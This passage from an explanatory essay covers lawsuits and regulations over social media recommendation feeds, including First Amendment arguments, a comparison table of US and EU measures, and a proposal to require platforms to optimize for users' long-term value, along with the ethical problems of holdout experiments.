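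The companies object that the laws restrict speech. In November 2025 Google and Meta each sued over California's law. In its complaint, published by Courthouse News (2025), Meta cites the First Amendment and a Supreme Court decision that described social media as a place where people speak on topics "as diverse as human thought". Meta argues that a platform deciding which posts to show, and in what order, is doing what a newspaper editor does. It also argues that users, including young ones, have a right to receive what others publish, and that a law making posts harder to find burdens that right.

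The editorial half of the argument is weakest for the feeds in this dispute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as expressive, but set aside the question of feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. A company that defends engagement ranking as giving people what they want is describing the second type. To claim an editor's protection, it has to say that the ranking expresses its own judgement, which makes it harder to blame users' tastes for the results. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against Meta and TikTok in a case over a California law, finding that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. Whether feeds for adults, who make up most users, are protected remains an open question.

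The measures touch quite different parts of a platform:

| Measure | What it touches | Whose feed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Nothing in the product; damages only | – |
| New Mexico order | Time spent | Minors in New Mexico |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Time spent and interface; chronological feed as an option | Teenagers in the settling states |
| TikTok's settlement with Alabama | Time spent and interface; chronological or similar feed as an option | Teenagers in Alabama |
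| EU findings on TikTok (February) and Meta (July) | Mainly the interface | Users in the EU, if confirmed |
| EU finding on TikTok (November) | Ranking objective | Users in the EU, if confirmed |
| EU KIDS Act | Ranking signals | Children in the EU, if passed |
| SB 976 and SAFE for Kids Act | Default feed | Minors without parental consent |

### Requiring a measure of long-term value

None of the measures in the table regulates the launch metric, so a company could obey all of them and still ship every change that raises the number of daily users. To address this gap, *Better Feeds* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that lawmakers require platforms to offer a feed optimized for long-term value to users and make it the default for minors. Platforms would also have to run long-term holdouts and publish the combined results for independent auditors to check.

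The proposal suits the problem because it targets the outer optimizer, which the companies now guide with metrics that favour them. It would also have shown whether people who got fewer objectionable posts in the "bad for the world" experiment were still opening the app as often as everyone else a year later. If they were, Facebook would have learned that it could improve the feed without losing visits. If not, the public would have learned how much worse the company was making its users' feeds for the sake of revenue.

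Defining long-term value is the obvious difficulty. If each company chooses its own measure, it can choose retention and change nothing. If a regulator chooses, it will probably settle on a few survey questions, and companies will learn to raise their scores on them.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review described a control group of about 10% of users for whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. American senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026. Withholding changes meant to raise engagement carries much less risk than withholding protections, and a law that required holdouts would have to distinguish the two.

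Even a well-run holdout would not detect the trap the students described, because the friends of the people in it would still be on the app. But a regulator could, without access to the ranker, ask a sample of users every year how much they would pay for everyone to leave the app at once.
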